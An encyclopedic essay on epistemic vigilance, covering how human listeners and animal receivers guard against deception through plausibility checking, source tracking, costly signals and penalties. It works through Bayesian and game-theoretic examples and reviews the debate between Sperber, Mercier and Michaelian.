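# Epistemic vigilance: how listeners guard against deception, and whether a speaker who can predict them could get past it

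## Communication, deception and the problem of trust

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms listeners use to guard against misinformation from other people. Sperber, Clément and colleagues proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that humans have a suite of such mechanisms, and that communication would no longer be beneficial without them. The subject draws on cognitive psychology, the philosophy of language, evolutionary biology and the economics of information.

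People depend on others for much of what they know. Judged on competence alone, trusting what others say seems a good policy, because they are on average mistaken no more often than the listener and know things the listener does not. But the listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce an effect, such as a sale, a vote or forgiveness. A true message often produces that effect best, but sometimes a false one does, which gives the speaker a reason to send it. The puzzle is why people still communicate so much despite this risk of deception.

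Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that God had given humans matching dispositions to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs took nearly the opposite view of animal signals, arguing that animals signal in order to manipulate others. In *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, Sperber (2001) argues that both positions are too extreme. He holds that communication is stable within a species only if speakers and listeners both gain from it in the long run, which requires their interests to overlap but not to coincide.

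### Lying, deceiving, persuading, manipulating

Communication here is intentional and overt, which means that a speaker conveys information and makes it plain that she intends to. A neighbour who says "the bridge is out" is communicating, but one whose wet boots show that it has been raining is not, even though others can learn something from the boots. A "speaker" is anyone who sends a message, spoken or written, and a "listener" is anyone who has to decide whether to believe it.

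According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), lying is traditionally defined as telling another person something one believes to be false, with the intention that this person believe it. If Sophie tries to convince Nicole that she has no homework, knowing that she does, she has lied even if Nicole doesn't believe her. A lie can also turn out to be true, because the definition depends on what the speaker believes. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by sending them to look for his comrade in the cemetery, thinking the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade is there.

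*Lying and Deception* notes that several philosophers deny that a liar must intend to deceive. One of their examples is a guilty man who faces overwhelming evidence and says "I did not do it" with no hope of being believed. Whether or not such statements count as lies, they do not put anyone's beliefs at risk.

Misleading someone means causing them to believe something false, whether on purpose or by accident. Steffi accidentally misleads Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects it to be about C. S. Lewis. Deception, as usually defined, must be deliberate and must succeed, but it does not require a statement. A householder who packs a suitcase in view of a thief, to make him think the house will soon be empty, deceives the thief if he believes it. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, so lying and deception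 can each occur without the other. A listener who could spot every lie could therefore still be deceived, for example by paltering, the philosophers' term for using true statements to create a false impression.

Persuasion is the attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. In rational persuasion, the speaker offers reasons and lets the listener weigh them, as when a doctor explains what a drug does and why the patient needs it.

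Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports no agreed definition. Some accounts treat it as influence that bypasses reason, some as trickery, and some as pressure. Suppose the doctor makes it clear that a refusal will upset him, and the patient takes the drug to stay on good terms. On the pressure account that is manipulation, even if the drug is the right one. The trickery account bears more directly on vigilance. The philosopher Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as someone who passes off bad reasons as good ones. Manipulation is still hard to separate from persuasion, because a speaker may be able to manipulate with accurate information by choosing which information to present.

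### Understanding a message without accepting it

A speaker wants the listener to understand her and then to think or act accordingly, but he may do the first without the second. Sperber and colleagues express this with a distinction that Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson had drawn earlier. The speaker's informative intention is to inform the listener of something. Her communicative intention is to let him know that she has that informative intention. The listener has understood her once he recognises what she wants him to believe, even if he doesn't believe it.

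Some philosophers doubt that understanding what someone says can be separated so neatly from accepting it. Donald Davidson held that we understand other people's words by interpreting them, as far as possible, so that they are true by our own beliefs. On that view, understanding a speaker already involves a good deal of agreement. Sperber and colleagues answer with an example. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to dinner. Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies, "Joan has money." If Andy looked for the reading he already agrees with, he would take Barbara to mean that Joan has some money as opposed to none, which is too obvious to be worth saying. He instead takes her to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne, because that would be worth telling him, even though it contradicts what he believed. He can understand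 Barbara this way and still think she is wrong.

On this account, comprehension does require a tentative "stance of trust". The listener interprets the words as if he were going to accept them, though he may not accept them in the end.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had defended a stronger claim, that people automatically accept what they understand and reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. In a representative experiment, they showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE, and sometimes distracted them during the signal. As predicted, distracted participants later tended to remember false sentences as true. This fits acceptance by default, but participants also had little reason to remember that a sentence was false, since nothing follows from a Monishna not being a star. In 2005,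 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran otherwise similar experiments with statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. Listeners may still lean towards belief, but the evidence does not show that they have to believe a statement before they can reject it.

It is unclear whether other animals can understand a message without accepting it. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has given a run of false alarms. They might understand the calls and reject them, or they might have come to treat that individual's calls as noise, which is the simpler explanation. There is good evidence that humans can understand a message without accepting it, which lets them judge whether to believe it.

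### When believing pays

In Sperber's account of a single exchange, a trusting listener gains if the speaker is truthful and loses if she is not. A distrusting listener neither gains nor loses, apart from missing whatever a true message would have brought. The speaker's payoff depends only on whether the listener believes her. If he does not, she has wasted her effort, whether or not she told the truth.

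Numbers make the listener's problem easier to see. Let a true message be worth 1 to a listener who believes it, and let a false one cost him 4. Falsehoods often do cost more than truths bring in: good advice about a wild mushroom is worth a meal, and bad advice can be worth a hospital bed. If a share *p* of messages is true, a listener who believes everything gets on average

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4

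per message. That is zero when *p* is 0.8, so believing everything pays only when more than 80% of messages are true. At 90% he gains 0.5 per message, and at 70% he loses 0.5. More generally, if a truth brings a gain *G* and a falsehood a loss *L*, the break-even share is *L* / (*G* + *L*). Equal stakes put it at 50%. A falsehood that costs 99 times what a truth is worth puts it at 99%. A mostly honest speaker may therefore deserve belief about the time of a film and not about the terms of a loan.

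A listener who believes nothing is safe from deception but loses every true message. Between believing nothing and believing everything, even a crude filter helps a lot. Suppose that 70 of 100 messages are true, and that believing a true message gains the listener 1 point while believing a false one loses 4. A listener who believes them all ends up at 70 − 120 = −50. With a filter that stops half of the 30 false messages and wrongly stops 7 true ones, the listener accepts 63 true messages and 15 false ones and ends up at 63 − 60 = +3.

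Sperber points out that people usually go on believing friends, spouses and politicians whom they have caught lying, and he thinks they are right to. Each speaker knows things that nobody else knows, if only about herself, and a listener who stops believing her altogether loses that information. A lie she told when she stood to gain from it is also weak evidence about what she will say when she has nothing to gain by lying. He concludes that a listener does best to adjust his trust to each combination of speaker, situation and topic.

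### How talk could collapse

Suppose listeners could not tell honest speakers from liars, and the share of true messages fell so low that listeners did better to ignore what they heard. Speakers gain only when listeners believe them, and talking takes effort, so honest speakers and liars alike would stop talking. Universal trust would not last either. Speakers who noticed that listeners believed everything would lose their fear of detection and deceive more often, which would push the share of true messages down towards the point where listening does more harm than good.

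The forum essay *Communication Requires Common Interests or Differential Signal Costs* argues that there could be no language in which most sentences were lies, because nobody could learn what the sentences were supposed to mean.

In computer simulations, communication evolves more often when senders and receivers have more common interest. In *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) modelled populations of senders, who see which of three states the world is in and send one of three messages, and receivers, who respond with one of three acts. Sending a message doesn't reduce the sender's payoff, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common over time. Common interest runs from 0, where sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite order in every state, to 1, where their rankings agree. The simulations covered 1,500 random games at each of ten levels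 of common interest, with 1,000 random starting points for each game. Communication was by far the most likely outcome at 1 and very rare at 0.

In about 2% of the runs with wholly opposed rankings, receivers' acts still carried information about the world at the end. In most of these runs the two sides took turns exploiting each other, in cycles or in apparently chaotic patterns, and no run settled into a steady exchange. These cases disappeared when the simulations also allowed for mutation. Noble reached a similar result with his own simple models in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, where signalling evolved only when it served both parties.

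Sperber and colleagues infer from the persistence of human communication that people must calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit on average. The claim about calibration seems weaker than the claim about benefit. If communication lasts, listeners are probably benefiting from it, but that might be because speakers are mostly honest for reasons of their own, not because listeners are good at judging what to trust. Only evidence about how well listeners make that judgment can settle the question.

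### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

The standard rule for how much a message should change the beliefs of a listener who reasons well is Bayes' rule, a rule of probability named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman. The example of a used car shows how it works.

A buyer knows from experience that half of the cars of a certain kind are sound. That 50% is her prior, the probability she gives the claim before she hears a message. The seller says: "This car is sound." Suppose that every seller with a sound car says this, and that half of the sellers with a faulty car say it too. Out of 200 such cars, the 100 sound ones produce 100 assurances and the 100 faulty ones produce 50. So 100 assurances in 150 are true, and the buyer should now give the claim a probability of 67%. That is her posterior. In general:

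posterior = (prior × chance of the message if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the message)

Here the numerator is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The overall chance of the message is the sum of the chances of both ways of getting it, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the result is 0.5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

Odds give the same result more quickly. The buyer starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the car is sound. The seller of a sound car is twice as likely to send the message as the seller of a faulty one, so she multiplies by two and gets 2 to 1. A more suspicious buyer with a prior of 20%, or 1 to 4, would also be correct to update to 1 to 2, or 33%, after hearing the same message.

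As before, a sound car is worth 1 to the buyer and a faulty one costs her 4, so she should buy only if the probability that the car is sound is above 80%. The seller's assurance has raised it only to 67%, so she should walk away. If only 10 of the 100 sellers with faulty cars gave the assurance, her posterior would be 100 in 110, or 91%, and she should buy. If 25 gave it, her posterior would be exactly 80%, and if all 100 did, it would stay at her prior of 50%.

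How well the rule works depends on the buyer's estimate of how often sellers lie. If she thinks 10 in 100 sellers lie when 50 do, she will be 91% sure of a claim that is true 67% of the time, and she will lose two thirds of a unit on the average purchase even though her arithmetic is correct. A seller who knew her estimate would know how much he could lie and still be believed.

Speakers already guess how their audience will check what they say. Sperber observes that, for a persuader, an effective argument is one that can withstand as much checking as the audience is likely to give it. Ordinary speakers guess roughly, and the audience often checks something they did not expect. It remains to ask how well listeners' filters work against the speakers they actually meet, and whether those filters would still work against a speaker who could predict them.

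## How signals stay honest when interests differ

Animals also have to communicate with others whose interests differ from theirs. A nestling gets more food if it begs as though it were starving, and a weak male gets more mates if females think he is strong. But if every animal exaggerated, signalling would collapse, as conversation would if everyone lied and nobody could tell. Biologists have been working out why this hasn't happened for about fifty years.

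### Manipulation and mind-reading

In 1978, Dawkins and Krebs described signals as manipulation, arguing against an older view that two animals share information to the benefit of both. Natural selection favours behaviour that helps the animal performing it, so they thought cooperation needed a special explanation. "If information is shared at all it is likely to be false information," they wrote. Searcy and Nowicki point out in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005) that this explains why an animal would send false signals but not why others would respond to them.

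Krebs and Dawkins (1984), in *Animal signals*, used the term mind-reading for predicting what another animal will do from telltale signs. A dog reads another dog's mind in this sense when it sees the other bare its teeth and runs before it is bitten. Mind-reading is useful, but it also gives a manipulator, in their words, "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". Other dogs can make this one run by baring their teeth, whether or not they are ready to fight.

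### How the arms race runs

A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites. At first this is not a signal, but dogs that notice it and retreat avoid injury. Then some dogs start baring their teeth to win a bone when they have neither the strength nor the inclination to attack, and it works. As bluffing spreads, dogs that always retreat lose a lot of food, so dogs that wait for a more convincing threat do better. Their resistance in turn favours bluffers that also growl, bristle and stare. With each round, the signal takes more effort to produce and the audience becomes harder to convince.

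In an arms race between deceivers and their victims, one side may adapt faster than the other. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs describe one reason for this, which they call the life-dinner principle. A rabbit runs for its life and a fox only for its dinner, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. By the same reasoning, a deceiver whose living depends on deception should have an advantage over victims that lose only a little each time.

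The race between signallers and receivers can end with receivers ignoring the signal, after which nobody gains by sending it. It can also reach an equilibrium, where neither side would do better by changing its behaviour alone, or it may never settle. Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) argue that game theorists find stable end points partly because their models give animals only a few strategies and complete knowledge of their surroundings. They suggest that in many circumstances evolution is away from any equilibrium much of the time.

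It is also unclear how often such a race begins. In Noble's simplest model, signallers used only the two least costly signals, if they signalled at all, and no race started. In a more complex simulation, signals became less costly as the two sides' interests converged. This fits another prediction by Krebs and Dawkins, that animals with common interests will communicate in "conspiratorial whispers" because the receiver wants to be persuaded.

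### How far shared interests go

Talk can be honest and useful simply because nobody gains by lying. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, Dean (2017) imagines villagers who must each decide whether to go hunting. The hunt succeeds only if everyone joins in, and success is worth 1 to each villager. Each also has a cost of hunting, which only he knows and which may be above 1. If they don't talk, nobody hunts, because each villager doubts that all the others will come, and the others' doubts give him more reason to stay at home. If they first call out "yes" or "no", everyone whose cost is below 1 can say yes, and they all go if nobody says no. Lying doesn't help, because a villager whose cost is above 1 gains nothing by saying yes, and one whose cost is below 1 would lose a worthwhile hunt by saying no.

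Economists call such messages cheap talk because the sender gives up nothing by sending them and the listener cannot verify them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much cheap talk can convey when interests only partly agree. In a version of their standard example, a branch manager knows how much money her branch could put to good use. This amount, *m* million pounds, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Head office wants to spend exactly *m*, and if it spends *y* its loss is (*y* − *m*)². The manager always wants *b* more than *m*, so her loss is (*y* − *m* − *b*)². Her bias, *b*, is 0.05, or £50,000.

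If head office believed exact figures, a manager whose branch needed £400,000 would ask for £450,000. Head office would learn to subtract £50,000, she would learn to add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. Crawford and Sobel proved that at equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which interval the true value lies in. The manager might say "low", "middling" or "high", and head office would spend the midpoint of the interval she named.

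These messages are honest only if the cut-offs are in the right places. A manager exactly at a cut-off must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise managers just to one side of it would send the wrong one. The amount she would like, *m* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints of the two intervals. With a little algebra, this gives

length of an interval = length of the interval below it + 4*b*

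With a bias of 0.05, each interval is 0.2 longer than the one below. If the lowest has length *L*, three intervals have lengths *L*, *L* + 0.2 and *L* + 0.4. These add up to 1, so *L* is 0.133 and the cut-offs are at 0.133 and 0.467. Four intervals would need 4*L* + 1.2 = 1, which makes *L* negative, so this bias allows at most three messages.

The manager tells the truth because the messages are too vague for her to exaggerate slightly. If her branch needs £100,000, she would like £150,000. Saying "low" gets her £67,000, which is closer to what she wants than the £300,000 she would get by saying "middling". Even with three messages, head office's average squared error falls by about four fifths, from 0.083 to 0.016. "Low" is more informative than "high", the message her bias favours, because it narrows *m* down to a range of £133,000 rather than £533,000.

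As the bias grows, fewer messages are possible, and above about 0.083 there can be at most two. At 0.25 the second interval would have to be longer than the first by 1, which is the whole range, so the manager can convey nothing at that bias or above. Even a small bias doesn't guarantee communication, because there is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the speaker picks messages at random and the listener ignores them. If interests are wholly opposed, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), no equilibrium is better for either side than babbling.

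### Signals that are hard to fake

When interests diverge too far for cheap talk to be reliable, something else has to stop signallers from lying, and sometimes it is a physical constraint. Biologists call a signal constrained in this way an index. For example, large toads croak more deeply than small ones, and a small toad can do little to deepen its croak.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that waste could also keep signals honest. A peacock's train makes him slower and more visible to predators, so a male who has survived with a large one has passed a test of his quality. Other biologists were sceptical at first. In their early genetic models, neither the handicap nor the females' preference for it spread when rare, partly because a choosy female's sons inherited the handicap and its disadvantages. The idea worked better once modellers assumed that a male grows a handicap only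 if he is in good condition, or grows it in proportion to his condition. In 1990 Alan Grafen published models in which handicaps were honest signals at equilibrium, and most biologists in the field accepted the idea.

Grafen's main condition was that the same signal must harm a poor-quality signaller more, relative to what he gains from it. Suppose a long train brings any peacock matings that add 10 units to his fitness, but also reduces a healthy male's fitness by 4 and a sickly male's by 12. The healthy male would gain 6 overall and the sickly one would lose 2, so only healthy males grow long trains, and females do well to prefer males that have them. If the train reduced both males' fitness by 4, both would grow one, and females could not use it to tell which was healthy.

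Grafen also argued the converse, that stable signals must be costly. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that this doesn't follow. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal therefore signals its exact quality. The cost of exaggerating keeps it honest, but it never incurs that cost because it never exaggerates. Lachmann and his colleagues also proved that the cost at equilibrium can be close to zero when costs rise smoothly, as long as they rise steeply enough just above the honest signal. Measuring the cost of honest signals therefore doesn't test the theory. To test it, biologists would have to alter a signal experimentally and see what happens to the animal that carries it.

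Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, reports the biologist Tom Getty's objection to the usual assumption that a successful courtship benefits every male equally. A better male may raise more offspring from it. Differences in benefit alone can also keep signals honest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging harder is more worthwhile for the hungry chick even if begging is equally taxing for both.

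### Penalties for lying

Male house sparrows have black bibs, and males with larger bibs tend to be better fighters. A bib takes very few resources to grow, so a weak sparrow could presumably grow a large one. But other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength, and a weak bird loses those fights. Exaggerating therefore harms a bird, while signaling honestly does it almost no harm.

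Lachmann and colleagues think peacocks can't use a signal this easy to produce because peahens can't check it. A peahen learns how good a male's genes were only from her offspring, when it is too late to punish him. A sparrow, by contrast, can test a rival at once by moving closer or starting a fight. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict that easily produced signals will occur where interests coincide or the receiver can check the claim, and that signals elsewhere will be burdensome to produce.

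A penalty has to be larger to deter lies that are harder to detect. Suppose a lie gains the speaker 100, which he keeps even if caught, and has a one-in-four chance of being detected. He loses on average only if the penalty is above 400. If the chance of detection is one in a hundred, the penalty has to be above 10,000.

Penalties also depend on the harm a false claim does. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles per gallon. If he says 30, the buyer will be angry when she finds out, and may sue him or ruin his reputation. If he says 10, the claim is just as false, but she has little reason to punish him. The dealer therefore has the incentives an honest system needs, because the penalty rises sharply for exaggerating the mileage, which is the lie he is tempted to tell.

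Punishers also make mistakes. If sparrows often misread each other's bibs, honest birds get into harmful fights, so signals kept honest by punishment need to be precise. Penalties may, however, keep signals honest for longer than the effort of producing them does. A peacock that could grow an impressive train with less energy would leave more offspring, and enough such changes could make the train worthless as a signal. Signallers have no such control over penalties that receivers impose. This account is weakest in explaining why birds punish, since attacking a cheat is risky and the other sparrows benefit without taking part. Lachmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument still needs a formal explanation of why punishing is itself stable.

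### Why some deception persists

None of these mechanisms removes deception entirely. Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" when it is true often enough that receivers do better by heeding it than by ignoring it. A crustacean that has just moulted may threaten a rival with a claw too soft to fight with. The rival often does well to back off, because most animals that wave a claw can use it. Hurd compares receivers to people in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, who still accept the bills but treat each one as worth $19.

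A deceiver's success depends on how common deception is. When false signals are rare, receivers respond to nearly all of them. As false signals become more common, receivers gain less by responding to the signal and eventually stop. Deception can therefore persist at a low level without destroying the signal it exploits.

False signals need not be very rare, however. Hurd reports that in some bird species, about half of the alarm calls come when no predator is present, and the caller takes food that the rest of the flock has abandoned. The break-even share of true messages, *L* / (*G* + *L*), shows why the flock still flees. Suppose a bird loses food worth 1 unit by fleeing from a false alarm (*L*) and gains 99 units by fleeing from a real hawk (*G*). It should flee as long as more than 1% of alarms are true. Hurd and Getty doubt that such a bird is deceived, since it may be gambling with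 known odds. But a caller could still exploit it very often before the bird would do better to ignore the alarm.

Receivers can do better if they keep track of who is calling. Monkeys that stop responding to one individual after it gives several false alarms can still respond to everyone else. Searcy and Nowicki call this individually directed scepticism, and it can remove the benefit of lying for an animal that will need the same audience again.

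The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives false alarm calls to scare other animals away from food. Flower and colleagues described in 2014 how drongos vary these calls. An animal that has learned to ignore one call may still flee from another. A drongo only has to notice that a call has stopped working and try a different one, which doesn't require understanding its victims. Changing the call would presumably help less against listeners who recognised the individual bird.

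### What language changes

Michaelian concludes in *The Evolution of Testimony* that handicaps cannot explain why human speech is reliable, because honest statements generally take no more effort to make than dishonest ones. A weak man can say "I am strong" as easily as a strong man can. Words are not indices either, since their sounds have little to do with what they mean.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that attaching penalties to individual words would make language unworkable. They imagine a man asking a kinsman for food in a language with six words: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". To stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two, the word "two" would have to carry a heavy penalty, but that would also stop people from asking for two apples. The penalty has to depend on the whole sentence and on whether it is true, and listeners can arrange that by punishing speakers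 afterwards for false sentences.

This works only if listeners can find out what was false, and language makes that harder because it lets people talk about far more things. Thom Scott-Phillips, who studies the evolution of language, gives an example in the International Cognition and Culture Institute's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* (2015). Someone can ask for help with the cooking by pushing unchopped vegetables towards another person, but with words he can make requests about things distant in time and space. A sparrow can test a rival's bib on the spot, but a listener who is told what happened last year in another country usually can't test the claim. Language does make punishment easier, though, because people can tell each other who has lied, so a liar may lose the trust of people he has never met.

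Michaelian adds that some deterrents to lying don't depend on getting caught. Most people have learned to feel bad about lying, and it takes mental effort to invent a consistent story, hold back the truth and watch how the listener is taking it. Economists have built deterrents of this kind into models of communication, for example in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. These deterrents probably make ordinary speakers more honest, but they offer little protection against a speaker who feels no guilt and finds invention easy.

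Lachmann and colleagues expect people to fall back on costly signals, such as conspicuous spending, when they deal with each other only once, when nobody can verify a claim, or when the gain from a lie outweighs the likely punishment. In practice, people in those situations often have to decide whether to believe words alone.

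## The theory of epistemic vigilance

If words are cheap and often hard to check, it is odd that people believe so much of what they hear. Sperber and colleagues explain this by supposing that listeners can usually tell well enough what to believe. They offer the idea as a topic for research and call several of their own assumptions rather speculative, so readers have to piece the argument together. It runs roughly like this:

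1. People communicate all the time and rely heavily on what others tell them.
2. Speakers often stand to gain by misleading their listeners.
3. Talk costs too little for costly signalling to keep it honest.
4. If listeners lost by listening, on average, they would have stopped.

Therefore, listeners must be able to calibrate their trust, believing enough true messages and rejecting enough false ones to come out ahead.

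People communicate all the time. Parents teaching their children and people working on a joint task usually gain nothing by misleading each other. But in many other situations, the speaker and listener often want different things.

The 2010 article does not spell out the premise about costly signalling, which Michaelian takes from Sperber's earlier work. The premise rules out the explanation that biologists usually give for a peacock's train, but not other explanations for honesty. Shared interests can keep communication honest, as with the villagers who want to hunt together, and so can penalties, as with the sparrows' bibs. The argument therefore shows that something limits deception, but not that listeners' vigilance is what limits it.

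Michaelian also finds two versions of the conclusion in the article. In the stronger version, communication would collapse without vigilance, while in the weaker one it would survive but benefit listeners less. Which is right depends on how often speakers lie. If a listener gains 1 from each true message and loses 4 from each false one, as before, he has to filter messages or stop listening when fewer than 80% are true. If 90% are true, a perfect filter would raise his gain only from 0.5 per message to 0.9, so a filter would not be worth having if the time and effort it took outweighed that extra 0.4.

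### Trust that is not blind

Sperber and colleagues contrast vigilance with blind trust, not with trust in general. They compare it to how people walk down a crowded street. People walk close to strangers without hesitating, although a stranger might bump into them by accident or on purpose. They can do this because they watch where others are going, usually without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks drunk or aggressive. They can trust each other largely because everyone does this.

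Philosophers in Reid's tradition hold that people trust by default and examine a message only when they have a special reason to. Sperber and colleagues ask how a listener would recognise such a reason if he were not already somewhat vigilant. They suggest that every message may trigger two processes at once. The listener works out what the message means and why it would matter to him if it were true, and he also assesses whether to believe it.

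The first process requires the "stance of trust" that let Andy understand the remark about Joan's money. Sperber and colleagues allow that this might leave people with some bias towards believing what they hear, but they don't think such a bias would be irrational, because most communication is presumably honest. The two processes can also affect each other. Mazzarella (2015), in *Pragmatics and epistemic vigilance*, argues that listeners draw on their vigilance while interpreting, to cope with speakers who are deceptive or incompetent. For example, when a learner of English says "I am boring", a listener who keeps her inexperience in mind will realise that she is probably bored.

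The theory describes three filters. In plausibility checking, listeners compare a message with what they already believe. In source tracking, they judge and remember how competent and honest a speaker is on a given topic. In argument evaluation, they judge whether the reasons given support the conclusion, regardless of who gives them.

### Open vigilance

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, calls his version of the theory open vigilance and defends it in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In an interview, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he describes the name as a rebranding of the same idea. The word "open" emphasizes what he takes to be the filters' main function, letting good information in. Other people know things that listeners don't, and the better listeners can check what they are told, the more of it they can safely accept.

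This is why Mercier rejects the idea that gullible listeners became more sceptical in an arms race with deceivers. He thinks humans evolved to be less sceptical. If someone points to show a chimpanzee where something is, the chimpanzee usually takes no notice. Mercier puts this down to scepticism, since chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other. Humans rely on communication for nearly everything they do. If our last common ancestor was more like a chimpanzee in this respect, our ancestors gradually came to accept more of what others communicated.

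Reliable signals can make communication possible even between enemies. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of a pack of dogs. A sick or lame gazelle cannot do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as good evidence that the gazelle would outrun them.

Mercier admits that nobody knows exactly how our ancestors communicated. A chimpanzee that ignores a pointing finger might not understand what the finger is for, in which case its behaviour is no evidence of scepticism. A sceptical starting point also doesn't rule out a later arms race, because each new kind of message that listeners learned to accept gave speakers something new to exploit.

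The two views lead to different predictions about what happens when the filters fail. If people were gullible by nature and vigilance held their gullibility in check, a person whose filters were impaired would believe almost anything. Mercier predicts in *Not Born Yesterday* that such a person would become more conservative and fall back on what he already believed, much as a shop that accepts cards only when its terminal approves them accepts none when the terminal breaks.

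One way to test Mercier's prediction is to distract people, since they presumably check less when distracted. Distraction did seem to make Gilbert's participants more credulous, but the effect disappeared when it mattered whether a statement was false. Whatever such tests show, the prediction is about filters that have stopped working. A speaker who knows what her listeners check for can get past filters that work perfectly, so she has no need to tire or distract them.

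### Looking for lies and finding them

Michaelian grants that people look out for deception but doubts that they find much of it. A museum guard who looks into every visitor's bag but misses most of the knives is still vigilant in one sense, which Michaelian calls bare vigilance. Vigilance is effective if it often enables listeners to detect deception when it occurs, and he distinguishes three degrees of effectiveness. Vigilance is strongly effective if it is the main reason why listeners usually avoid deception, moderately effective if something else also contributes significantly, and weakly effective if something else is the main reason. He thinks the evidence supports only weakly effective vigilance.

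Much of the evidence in the 2010 article concerns whether people are vigilant, rather than how well they detect deception. Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently judge trustworthiness very fast, but the experiment did not test whether their judgments were correct. Mascaro and Sperber told children that a puppet "always tells lies", and those aged four and over inferred that the opposite of what it said was true. These children knew in advance that the puppet was a liar, whereas listeners usually have to find that out for themselves.

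They seem to be bad at it. In experiments where people judge whether someone is lying, they are right about 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A calculation shows how little such a filter is worth. Suppose a listener is right about 54% of true messages and 54% of false ones, and believes only those he judges to be true. With the same stakes as before, and a share *p* of true messages, he gets on average

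0.54*p* × 1 − 0.46(1 − *p*) × 4 = 2.38*p* − 1.84

per message. He breaks even when 77% of messages are true, which is only slightly below the 80% he would need if he believed everything. Once more than 82% are true, he does better to ignore his own judgement and believe everything, because his filter costs him more in rejected truths than it saves him in lies. A filter this weak is useful only between 77% and 82%. Outside that narrow range, the honesty of speakers decides whether he should listen.

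Michaelian also disagrees with Sperber and colleagues about how vigilance operates. They think that listeners monitor speakers all the time, mostly automatically and unconsciously. He thinks the drawbacks of constant monitoring would outweigh its benefits, because it takes attention and following up a suspicion can mean questioning someone closely, which is rude. In his view, listeners believe by default and think deliberately about a speaker's honesty only when something prompts them to, such as the speaker suddenly becoming nervous. He thinks a trusting listener can still tell when to be careful, because the attention needed to follow a speaker is enough to notice that she is behaving strangely. Michaelian thinks that these deliberate checks are usually accurate, but too rare to stop much deception.

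If listeners catch few lies and communication has lasted anyway, most messages must be honest. Studies of everyday lying also suggest that most people seldom lie, though Michaelian considers this evidence too limited to be conclusive by itself. He thinks people are mostly honest because lying causes guilt, takes mental effort and puts the liar's reputation at risk. Believing by default is then a good policy, because the listener learns many truths at the risk of accepting a few lies. Michaelian adds that this policy may have worked better for people in small groups, where lies often came to light later, than it does for people who deal with many strangers.

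The 54% figure may understate what listeners can do, because participants in a typical experiment watch videos of strangers. They know nothing about the speaker's record and often little about her interests. Sperber and colleagues accept that people are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, and call for research on how listeners adjust their trust to the speaker, the situation and the topic. Michaelian replies that people do not detect lies much better when they know the liar well.

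Their disagreement about plausibility checking may matter more. Michaelian thinks it takes too much effort to be common. Sperber and colleagues argue that it takes little effort, because a listener has already recalled the relevant beliefs to understand the message. If they are right, the listener can often catch a falsehood without noticing anything odd about the speaker.

### Why speakers are honest

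Sperber replied to Michaelian in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), arguing that listeners' vigilance is largely what makes speakers honest. The 2010 article had already suggested that vigilance limits the situations in which speakers benefit from dishonesty. Ticket inspectors have a similar effect. On a line with regular inspections, most passengers buy tickets, so the inspectors catch few people without one. The small number caught doesn't show that the inspections make no difference.

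Michaelian had rejected this explanation. A speaker has little to fear from listeners who spot lies barely more often than they would by guessing, but she may worry more about what they find out afterwards. Suppose a mechanic charges a customer for new brakes, and a month later the customer discovers that they are the old ones and warns his neighbours. Michaelian agrees that the prospect of being found out later deters lying, but he does not count this as vigilance because he uses the word only for detecting deception as it happens. Sperber and colleagues count children's preference for informants who have been right before as vigilance, so they would presumably count the customer's distrust of the mechanic too.

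The dispute is therefore partly about what to call vigilance, and partly about whether speakers would stay honest if listeners no longer checked claims, remembered who had lied, or told others.

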